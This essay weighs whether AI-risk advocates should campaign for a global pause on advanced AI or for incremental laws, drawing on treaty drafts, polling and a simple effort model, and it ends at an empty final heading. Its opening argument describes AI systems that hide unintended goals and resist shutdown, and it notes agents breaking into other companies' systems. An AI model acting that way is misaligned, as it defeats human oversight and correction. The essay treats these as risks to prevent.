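# Keeping AI existential risk in public view while pursuing incremental policy

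## The two aims and how they can conflict

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Some AI researchers and a growing number of campaigners and politicians believe that advanced AI poses such a risk. Many of them want a pause in the development of more capable AI, usually one that is global, enforced, and lasts until developers can show that going further is safe. Legislatures mostly debate incremental policy, meaning measures short of a pause, such as safety reporting, independent audits, incident reports, and whistleblower protection. An advocate who believes in the risk has to decide how much effort to put into keeping it in public view and how much into pursuing incremental policy, and work on either aim can help or damage the other.

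The worry about extinction mainly concerns superintelligence, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and although they can test what a system does, they cannot reliably tell what goals the training has produced. A system with goals its makers never intended would have a reason to hide them and to resist shutdown, because almost any goal is harder to reach once the system is switched off. If it were also far better than its makers at planning, persuasion and computer security, people would be competing with it for resources and control at a disadvantage. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, holds that no method exists to contain such a system. The Machine Intelligence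 Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has worked on the problem since the 2000s, says in the *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds one with present methods. Many other researchers doubt one step or another of this argument, and even those who accept it disagree about the odds.

### What each aim would require

MIRI's draft describes in detail what stopping AI development everywhere would involve. It starts as a deal between the United States and China, which other countries would join later. The two governments would limit how many floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) could go into training a model. Inspectors would monitor any training run above 10²² operations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. That limit would prevent companies from training even another GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023.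 MIRI notes that GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ operations, and that about 30 models had done so by 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full version of the draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want people to keep the safe applications they already have.

Software is hard to monitor, so the signatories would enforce the agreement mainly through hardware. Most AI chips pass through a handful of companies, and anyone with a cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly $500,000 worth, would have to move it into a monitored facility. The signatories would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, since these make a dangerous system cheaper to build. If a country went ahead anyway, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take targeted cyber or military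 action.

PauseAI (2024), a volunteer-based protest movement, made a looser proposal in which all members of the United Nations would sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would approve large training runs and new releases. Companies could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety.

A conditional pause is a halt that starts only after a stated trigger, such as a dangerous test result. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty under which countries would pause once their AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* justifies waiting on the grounds that many people do not find an immediate global pause politically palatable, since the most dangerous systems may still be a long way off.

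Incremental policy does not require a treaty. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for what they called a minimum: binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits of advanced models, and a national floor that leaves states free to go further. They also supported whistleblower protection and child safety rules for chatbots as additional measures. None of this would stop a company from training a larger model unless the government set a standard that the company could not meet. In the same letter, the groups wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks".

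### Who asks for what

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat server, and it now has a presence in more than 15 countries. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation.) Its public demand is a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a means to an end and say they would back a better means if one appeared. But they argue that nobody can rally a movement behind a carefully hedged portfolio of policies.

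ControlAI lobbies lawmakers directly for a prohibition on superintelligence. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and won the support of more than 110 in Britain (ControlAI, 2026). It also uses ordinary legislation. One of its parliamentary supporters submitted an amendment on superintelligent AI to a British cybersecurity bill, and ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. MIRI's proposed treaty puts it close to ControlAI, but its Technical Governance Team also welcomed a US Senate bill for federal testing of advanced AI, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as "an exciting step".

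The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised two of the three public statements described below, is harder to classify. On 24 September, its president demanded in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) that every country license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt the most dangerous work, particularly recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Eight days earlier, FLI had signed the much milder letter to the Senate.

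Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund concentrate on legislation, and all three signed that letter. In autumn 2026, the Action Fund's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, was gathering names through Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by YouTube creators for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaigners want governments to track AI chips and to prohibit smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public agrees to go ahead. These demands are close to those of MIRI and FLI.

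### Three public statements

The issue reached a wide public a few months after ChatGPT's release. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Nine days later, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the letter did not call for an end to all AI research or to products already on the market.

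Further down, the same letter proposed incremental measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, audits, liability, and public money for safety research. No leading lab announced a pause. When the six months ran out, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). A month later it joined Encode, then called Encode Justice, in an open letter calling for AI licensing.

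On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that proposed no policy. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who would probably not have signed a call to stop their own work. According to its preamble, the statement was needed because people who worried about the most severe risks found it difficult to say so. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, which announced the release, the organisers hoped to move the risk further into the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme.

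The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, again made a demand. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The institute's pages give different totals, with 71,390 signatures on the statement's own site and 134,015 in the list of open letters. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets no fixed period or technical limit, and it doesn't specify what companies may train in the meantime or who would certify the consensus. Signatories did not all interpret it the same way, and Hardin quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as insisting that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

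### How the aims can conflict

Both aims were before Congress in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), while senators from both parties negotiated a safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The two aims can conflict in at least four ways for advocates who care about both.

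The two aims compete for limited money and staff. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and ControlAI produced its 2025 results with fewer than 15 people, including only one each for Canada and Germany. An organiser who spends the summer preparing a march has less time to mark up a bill, and donors face the same choice on a larger scale. Da Rui and Fournes include "crowding out" in their own list of ways PauseAI could fail, meaning that it might absorb funding and attention that would do more good elsewhere. They concede that this is hard to observe, because nobody sees how the money would otherwise have been used. One proxy they suggest is whether PauseAI's donations come from the same pool as funding for other valuable work.

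A popular campaign can also damage credibility with lawmakers. Somebody lobbying for an audit bill needs to seem reasonable, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports the writer Anton Leicht's worry that such a campaign links serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Just before the article appeared, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a member of the activist group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI, a separate group, both condemned violence, but a congressional staffer may confuse the two.

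Moderates can do damage too. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complains that some people in AI safety still treat certain AI companies as the good guys, and advocates who are close to the industry may look to the public like part of it. Pursuing both aims can also seem inconsistent. A lawmaker who hears one day that AI may kill everyone, and the next that a reporting requirement would be welcome, may wonder how seriously to take the warning.

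Bargaining raises the question of what advocates give away. In US politics the usual price is preemption, a federal law's overriding of state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an offer of this kind from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A group whose goal is a federal safety statute might find three years a fair price. It looks worse to anyone who shares ControlAI's view that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, or who expects the strongest laws to start in the states. PauseAI's 2024 proposal singled out California, home to virtually all the leading AI companies, as a place that should pause on its own. (Da Rui and Fournes now rule out asking for unilateral pauses.)

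Groups with both aims have so far taken similar public positions on preemption. The signatories of the Senate letter warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards, and the Future of Life Institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026) calls preemption without meaningful guardrails a handout to Big Tech. The groups could still disagree about which guardrails count as meaningful.

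Passing a weak law may also change the chance of passing a strong one later. This carry-over effect can be negative or positive. Legislators have little time and may feel they have dealt with AI once they have passed one law, and supporters may stop campaigning. But a weak law can also create an agency with staff, get companies used to inspection, and produce evidence for a stronger one. The weak law may also not last. Transformer lists the Biden administration's 2023 executive order and the EU's AI Act among the successes of quiet, expert-led advocacy, but adds that the Trump administration rescinded the order and that the EU was set to dilute and delay the act.

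### How the aims can help each other

Public pressure for a pause may help smaller bills pass. Da Rui and Fournes recount that at a conference in Brussels, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. Her difficulty was salience, which is how important people find an issue compared with other issues, rather than which side they take. In the poll that FLI released with its 2025 statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, but a person can hold that opinion and never vote on it. PauseAI wants to organise people who would vote on it. Da Rui and Fournes argue that such a constituency would help any serious safety policy, and they expect other organisations to write the policies. A loud demand for a pause may also make an audit requirement look moderate, although radicals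 can instead reduce support for their moderate allies.

Incremental policy can also help bring about a pause, because a pause needs monitoring and reporting systems that smaller laws could build. MIRI does not expect governments to move straight to its treaty. In the path it sketches, the United States and China first track chips and research at home and share limited information, then notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate verifiable limits. MIRI's plan for catching cheats also includes protected channels for whistleblowers, which the signatories of the Senate letter thought worth the attention of Congress. A conditional pause needs such systems from the start, because without evaluators who can examine a model and report what they find, no government would know that the condition for pausing had been met.

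## Measuring public attention to AI risk

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, yet they rank it low among the issues they care about. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of the 1,502 registered voters in one poll said AI was moving too fast, while the full sample ranked AI last on a list of 13 issues. The poll was for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched in September 2026, after the AI industry had opposed him in his failed run for Congress in New York.

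A person can want AI to slow down and still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. Politicians care more about the issues that decide votes, because those determine whether they keep their seats. Suppose that 68,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want a pause and 25,000 oppose one. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a candidate who backs the pause gains 680 votes and loses 1,250.

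Low salience also affects who makes policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from the Seismic Foundation and its partners, draws on political science to argue that elites and institutions mostly settle the issues the public ignores (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). It predicts that such outcomes will favour the industry, given the strength of the technology lobby and the Trump administration's views. If this is right, advocates of an audit bill need salience almost as much as advocates of a pause do.

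### Questions that ask for agreement

The most common measure is a question about whether people support something, and the answers depend heavily on its wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, by Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC, and YouGov for *The Economist*.

| Pollster and dates | Question, shortened | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
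|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Should US AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should they stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down | no figure | no figure |
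| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

The totals range from 55% to 77%, a far wider spread than sampling error of about three points could produce. CBS and Quinnipiac asked similar questions a week apart, but 12% of CBS respondents wanted companies to stop, compared with 30% of Quinnipiac respondents. Quinnipiac limited the halt to "powerful AI systems" and gave it an end point, which is closer to what most pause campaigners want, so 30% is probably the fairer estimate of support for their demand. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

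People also support incompatible policies. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of American adults, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe, so many must have supported both.

Support for a ban on AI development can depend on the alternative offered. In the survey behind the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters mostly chose between pairs of policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it. Required safety standards beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but a temporary ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. The institute promotes AI regulation and drew its sample from opt-in web panels, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but neither fact seems likely to explain the reversal.

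Incremental-first advocates can point to the 66% as evidence that the public already prefers what they are asking for. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also supports them: 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Pause-first advocates can answer that the United States had no binding federal standards at the time, so the realistic comparison was with no regulation. Both sides are reading the data correctly, but they disagree about what Congress would do if it did not pass a pause.

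Party differences matter too, since a federal law usually needs votes from both parties. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 10 points in Fox's January poll and 22 to 27 points in the three autumn polls with party figures. Differences in question wording may explain some of this variation, but concern about AI could be turning into a Democratic cause. Neither party has won much trust on AI so far. AP-NORC found that 23% trust the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% say neither can do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

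### Questions that ask for priorities

To measure salience directly, pollsters often ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. The question is open-ended, so it doesn't prompt anyone to mention AI. But most people name only one or two problems, so an issue that everybody considered third most important would hardly show up in the results. People also choose their own labels, and somebody who expects AI to take their job may well answer "unemployment".

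In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that when people were asked without prompting which problems they considered important, AI came behind war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The researchers conclude that people see AI as one of many pressures that make life less stable. The low ranking therefore probably understates how much people worry about AI. It may still overstate how much they worry about extinction, because much of the worry is about jobs and relationships.

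A ranking task gives every respondent the same list of issues, which solves the problem of labels. The September poll for Bores's organisation used one, and its result is more credible because the sponsor would presumably have preferred AI to rank higher. But a ranking shows only the order of the issues, so the one in last place might trail the next by one point or by thirty. The pollster also decides which 13 issues appear. The poll came out seven weeks before the midterm elections, so it can't show how the end of the campaign affected AI's position.

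A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, which ended on 5 October, shows how many see AI as a threat to American workers, but not whether that worry would decide their vote. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 84% called AI a threat, ahead of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) and illegal immigration (60%). Respondents didn't have to choose between these threats, so the figures don't show which one matters most to them. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI is not the top issue for most Americans and should not be, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same poll.

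National averages can also hide small groups that care a great deal. Seismic asked its respondents to place themselves between fifteen pairs of opposed statements, then used clustering to sort them into twenty groups. Five groups were more concerned about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and also more willing to take civic action. Seismic estimates that one of these, which it calls Tech-Positive Urbanites, has 20.2 million members across the five countries. They use AI eagerly but are also acutely worried about its risks. A group like that can matter to a politician even if AI stays near the bottom of the national list, although respondents often overstate how politically active they are.

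### Whether fear of losing control has fallen

Reports of Seismic's work also give incompatible figures for public concern about losing control of AI. A writer on an online forum reported in 2026 that Seismic had found this concern falling from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who include Seismic staff, describe it as "holding steady", with around 60% of people concerned in various polls, including their own.

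Neither account gives the survey question. Seismic did its fieldwork in a single month, so the earlier figure in the claimed fall must come from another survey, probably with a different question. Counting answers differently could alone produce a drop of that size. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. Comparing the total from one such survey with the "very concerned" share from another would show concern falling by about half even if opinion had not changed. This may not be how the 36% arose, but without the wording nobody should cite it as a trend.

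The autumn polls fit the steadier figure better. 商傳媒 reports that 62% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers a poll from that September with almost the same result. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher, perhaps because its question was about what future systems could "potentially" do and did not require believing that AI would escape control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments.

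Tracking a trend requires the same pollster to repeat the same question, as Quinnipiac has done. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure had not risen further by late September, when it was 53%, even though AI agents had broken into other companies' systems over the summer. The question is about daily life, so it may not capture fear of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), by contrast, describes growing concern in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

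### Searches, letters and votes

Search data are cheap, almost immediate, and harder to fake than poll answers, because nobody searches to please an interviewer. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where governments discussed AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

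This is decent evidence that the 2023 statements got press coverage without much public curiosity. It is weaker evidence of public opinion, because worried people may search for other phrases and people who search for "AI extinction" may think the idea is ridiculous. Search tools also usually report a term's popularity relative to other terms or to its own peak, so "near zero" on a chart can still mean many searches.

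Letters, calls and donations take time or money, so they are a better sign of how strongly people feel. However, the people who take such actions are unrepresentative, and a campaign can use a web form to generate thousands of identical emails. A legislator may learn more from twenty letters that constituents wrote themselves. Pollsters sometimes try to predict political action by asking whether a candidate's position would change someone's vote. But asking about one position makes it seem more important than it will when people vote, because the candidates will also differ in a dozen other ways.

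Politicians trust votes more than any other measure of public attention. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, the AI researcher Krueger (2026) reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 midterms. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a moratorium on building data centres. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire adopted the same demand and won. Krueger, who founded a non-profit that warns about AI and wants an indefinite international moratorium, argues that these voters wanted a pause on AI itself.

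The results support the narrower claim that candidates can win or lose on an issue connected to AI, which a poll cannot show. But the measures concerned data centres, which people oppose because of electricity bills and the effect on their neighbourhoods as well as the AI that companies train there. Krueger's evidence for the wider claim is opinion polls from before the election. Exit pollsters could help separate these motives by asking voters which issue decided their vote and listing data centres separately from AI safety.

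Greater public attention to AI has made some politicians want to act, though they favor different policies. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders says that AI became "a major campaign issue all over the country" and calls for a pause. In the same article, Representative George Whitesides, a co-founder of the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one.

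### The 68% for the Sanders–Casar bill

The most useful poll for pause advocates that autumn measured support for a bill whose text was not yet public. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, released its results on 9 September, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported them the next day. The sponsors unveiled the legislation on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

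Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters whether they would support the proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently. Overall, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. It had majority support among Democrats (72%), independents and third-party voters (70%) and Republicans (63%). Common Dreams does not name a client who paid for the poll. It also does not print the full question, so readers can't tell whether voters heard Sanders's name, any argument against the bill, or a definition of "advanced".

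A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the 43-point lead is not due to chance. The result is good evidence that most voters do not find the general idea extreme, and that a Republican who supported it would not immediately be at odds with most Republican voters. It also points in the same direction as a poll from late October. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters in that poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

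Voters had not seen the bill's text, so the 68% does not measure support for it. The question combined a ban and a pause, and people who wanted only one of them may have said yes. The poll did not ask whether people would base their vote on the issue. It also can't show whether support would survive a campaign that warned about China or job losses, or whether people prefer the bill to something milder. When pollsters offered other options, a much smaller share chose the strongest one: 30% for Quinnipiac's conditional stop, 21% for the AI Policy Institute's ban and 12% for CBS's stop.

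A more informative poll would divide the sample at random. Half would hear only a description of the bill, and the other half would also hear the best objection to it and a rival proposal for mandatory standards. Everyone would then say whether the issue would make them vote against a candidate they otherwise preferred. The resulting figure would almost certainly be below 68%, but a legislator would have more reason to believe it.

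### Indicators worth tracking

No single measure is enough, but an advocate could follow a few, as long as the question and the pollster stay the same each time.

- AI's place in a fixed list of issues, together with the share of voters who put it in their top three. It was last of 13 in September 2026. If it stays there while the "too fast" majority grows, support is not turning into salience.
- The share who are "very concerned" about a threat to human survival, 38% in Quinnipiac's September poll. A fall in that share while the 73% total holds would mean that the strongest concern is weakening, and the headline figure would hide it.
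- The gap between the parties. AP-NORC's was 22 points, with 54% of Republicans saying that AI is developing too fast. A wider gap would be a warning, especially if the Republican share dropped below half, as it already has on CBS's question.
- Support for a pause when mandatory standards are the alternative, which was 21% in June. Pause campaigners should worry if this stays flat while one-sided polls like the 68% improve. Advocates of any regulation should worry if the option of no rules begins to gain.
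- Messages that constituents write to legislators without a campaign's template. It is a bad sign if they stop whenever the campaign stops sending reminders, or if they mention electricity bills and never the dangers of AI itself.

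## Dividing effort between a pause and smaller laws

Few pause advocates oppose smaller laws, and some people who work on smaller laws would welcome a well-enforced global pause. The two groups disagree about where the next year of work or the next grant should go.

Groups do not always have to choose between campaigning for a pause and supporting smaller laws. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety and wants an international ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, said in June 2026 that a group campaigning for strong measures loses almost nothing by endorsing California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because neither was competing with a stronger bill. Both are transparency measures for the largest AI developers. The choice is harder when passing the smaller law would take months of staff time.

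### A model of the choice

A small illustrative model, with hypothetical numbers, helps separate the disagreements. In it, a weak law is worth *W* and a strong measure, such as a global pause, is worth *S*. One unit of effort, perhaps a year's work by a small team, raises the weak law's chance of passing by *a* or the strong measure's by *b*. Passing the weak law changes the strong measure's chance by *k*, the carry-over effect. Each unit of campaigning for the strong measure also changes the weak law's chance by *m*, which can be positive or negative.

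A unit of effort on the weak law is then worth a(W + kS), and a unit on the strong measure is worth bS + m(W + kS). Suppose the strong measure is a pause worth 30 times as much as the weak law (W = 1, S = 30), but a unit of effort raises the pause's chance of passing only a tenth as much (a = 0.05, b = 0.005).

| Carry-over effect (k) | Effect of pause campaigning on the weak law (m) | Value of a unit spent on the weak law | Value of a unit spent on the pause |
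|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| −0.05 | 0 | −0.025 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

When m is zero, the two uses of effort are equally valuable at k = b/a − W/S, or about 0.067. Working on the weak law is then the better use of effort if passing it would raise the chance of a pause by more than about seven percentage points.

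Making the pause more valuable can never raise the threshold above b/a, which is 0.1 here. With S at 300, the threshold is still only 0.097. So someone could believe that nothing short of a pause will prevent extinction and still do more good by working on an audit bill, as long as the bill helped enough with the pause.

The last two rows show how much m matters. A pause campaign loses more than half its value if it frightens legislators away from all AI safety bills, but it becomes more valuable than direct work on an audit requirement if it makes that requirement look moderate.

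### The case for the pause

Dickens is glad when weak regulations pass, but he would put additional effort into strong ones because he thinks weak laws are unlikely to prevent extinction by themselves and superintelligence may arrive soon.

He reaches the first conclusion by going through the weak laws one at a time. He thinks whistleblower protection would bring a small benefit with no downside. He also likes limits on chip exports, which could slow AI development abroad and reduce competitive pressure. He thinks less of mandatory safety frameworks, since most leading companies already publish them and will drop them when they become inconvenient. He can't see the point of making companies disclose large training runs in advance unless a government also restricts the runs.

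Most of the benefits Dickens finds are indirect, such as the monitoring that a pause would need and test results that could alarm governments into acting. In the model, these benefits are part of k, so they count only if one law leads to another. Dickens looked for evidence of that and found it inconclusive. In the model, this uncertainty favours the pause. An advocate who thinks k is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.05 should use the average, 0.025, which makes the weak law worth about 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the pause. But Dickens calls the arguments for his own view "far from definitive".

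*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, gives a rough idea of how much W and S might differ. It cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. Under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown, he first put the risk at about 7% and later at about 19%. The later estimate implies a reduction of 26 percentage points. If a weak law reduced the risk by one point, S would be 26 times W, close to the ratio in the model. However, these are one forecaster's judgements, and his revision shrank the implied reduction by 12 points.

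The same essay argues that a lack of political will is the main obstacle to an agreement, and that many officials have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. By its count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three were pushing for safety even to their own disadvantage. American AI governance had about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the essay recommends at least as many advocates as researchers. It cites Canada, where a single ControlAI organiser formed a cross-party group of MPs and triggered parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The author acknowledges an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of advocacy.

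This is a good argument for explaining the danger to more people, but it doesn't show that they should hear about a pause bill in particular. Weak laws need political will too. According to the essay itself, the EU could impose no meaningful penalties under its AI Act, even on companies that plainly break it. A legislator who understands the risk is more likely to vote for either measure, so explaining the risk raises both a and b.

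A lobbyist can win support for an audit bill without mentioning extinction. When the audits become inconvenient, the legislators who voted for them may not know why they were required. Someone asking for a pause, however, has to explain the risk of extinction, because no lesser danger would justify the request.

Dickens's second reason, that time is short, is weaker than it looks. Let k = 0.1, and let p be the probability that AI development leaves enough time for a pause. If p is the same for a direct campaign and for the route through a weak law, the campaign is worth 0.15p and the weak law is worth 0.05 + 0.15p. The weak law is worth more however small p is, because its direct benefit of 0.05 doesn't depend on having time for a pause.

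Short timelines favour the pause campaign only if it is faster than starting with smaller laws. It may well be, since the smaller-laws route means passing a law, staffing an agency, collecting evidence and then passing a second law. If the pause campaign were certain to finish in time, it would be the better choice whenever the smaller-laws route had less than a two-thirds chance of doing so. However, a treaty also takes years. A national pause could come much sooner, but it is the version that the most persistent critic of pause campaigns worries about.

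### A pause without its treaty

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht responded in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose it. If the United States paused alone, he argued, chips, money and researchers would move elsewhere, probably beyond the reach of democratic legislatures. A treaty could prevent this only if nearly every country joined, because a single unwilling country could host the industry.

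He does not expect politicians to wait for a treaty. Existential-risk advocates would be junior partners in a coalition that also worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies. When its members bargained over details, the provisions that mattered most for safety, such as limits on what companies develop internally, could be the first to be dropped. Politicians approaching a presidential primary would have a strong incentive to pass the domestic bill and leave the diplomacy for later.

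Leicht also thinks that AI has so far been developed under lucky conditions, and he fears that developers would start again under worse ones after a pause. Progress needs huge data centres, which governments can track. Several private companies share the lead, so no government or monopolist controls the technology, and democracies control most of the supply chain.

This means that S can't be a single number in the model. Suppose a pause with a treaty is worth 30, a pause without one is worth −10, and q is the chance that a successful campaign produces the treaty. The campaign's goal is then worth 40q − 10 on average. At q = 0.5 that comes to 10, and a unit of campaigning is worth 0.05, the same as a unit spent on a weak law with no carry-over effect. Below q = 0.25, the campaign does harm on average, a conclusion an advocate can reach without doubting the danger.

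An April reply, *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, rejects the assumption that q is low. It predicts that the American security establishment would strongly oppose a unilateral pause, and that the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. It also argues that Congress would pause AI only if many people feared for humanity's future, and that this fear would also shape the details of the pause. Leicht's argument would therefore require safety advocates to have just enough influence to make a pause popular but too little to determine what it contains, which the reply considers unlikely. A commenter on the reply added that the data centre bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws.

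In the same discussion, Leicht replied that the rebuttal also depends on a coincidence. Security officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular pause for months or years while diplomats negotiated, but too weak to block it. He is right about the timing, since Congress can pass a domestic bill much faster than diplomats can negotiate a treaty.

The bill's contents are harder to predict. The export clause shows that sponsors will put an international element into a first draft, but not that it would survive negotiation. Leicht had already objected that supply chains would move to avoid such controls.

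A second disagreement is about whether a pause without a treaty would do harm. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She thinks badly designed rules will mostly slow AI down by accident, which is still an improvement. This doesn't address the worry that a slowdown in one country would speed up development in another. But many pause advocates believe that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. If they are right, the delay is a benefit, and little is lost when development moves abroad. People who think the builder's identity matters, as Leicht does, will value the same delay much less.

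### The case for smaller laws

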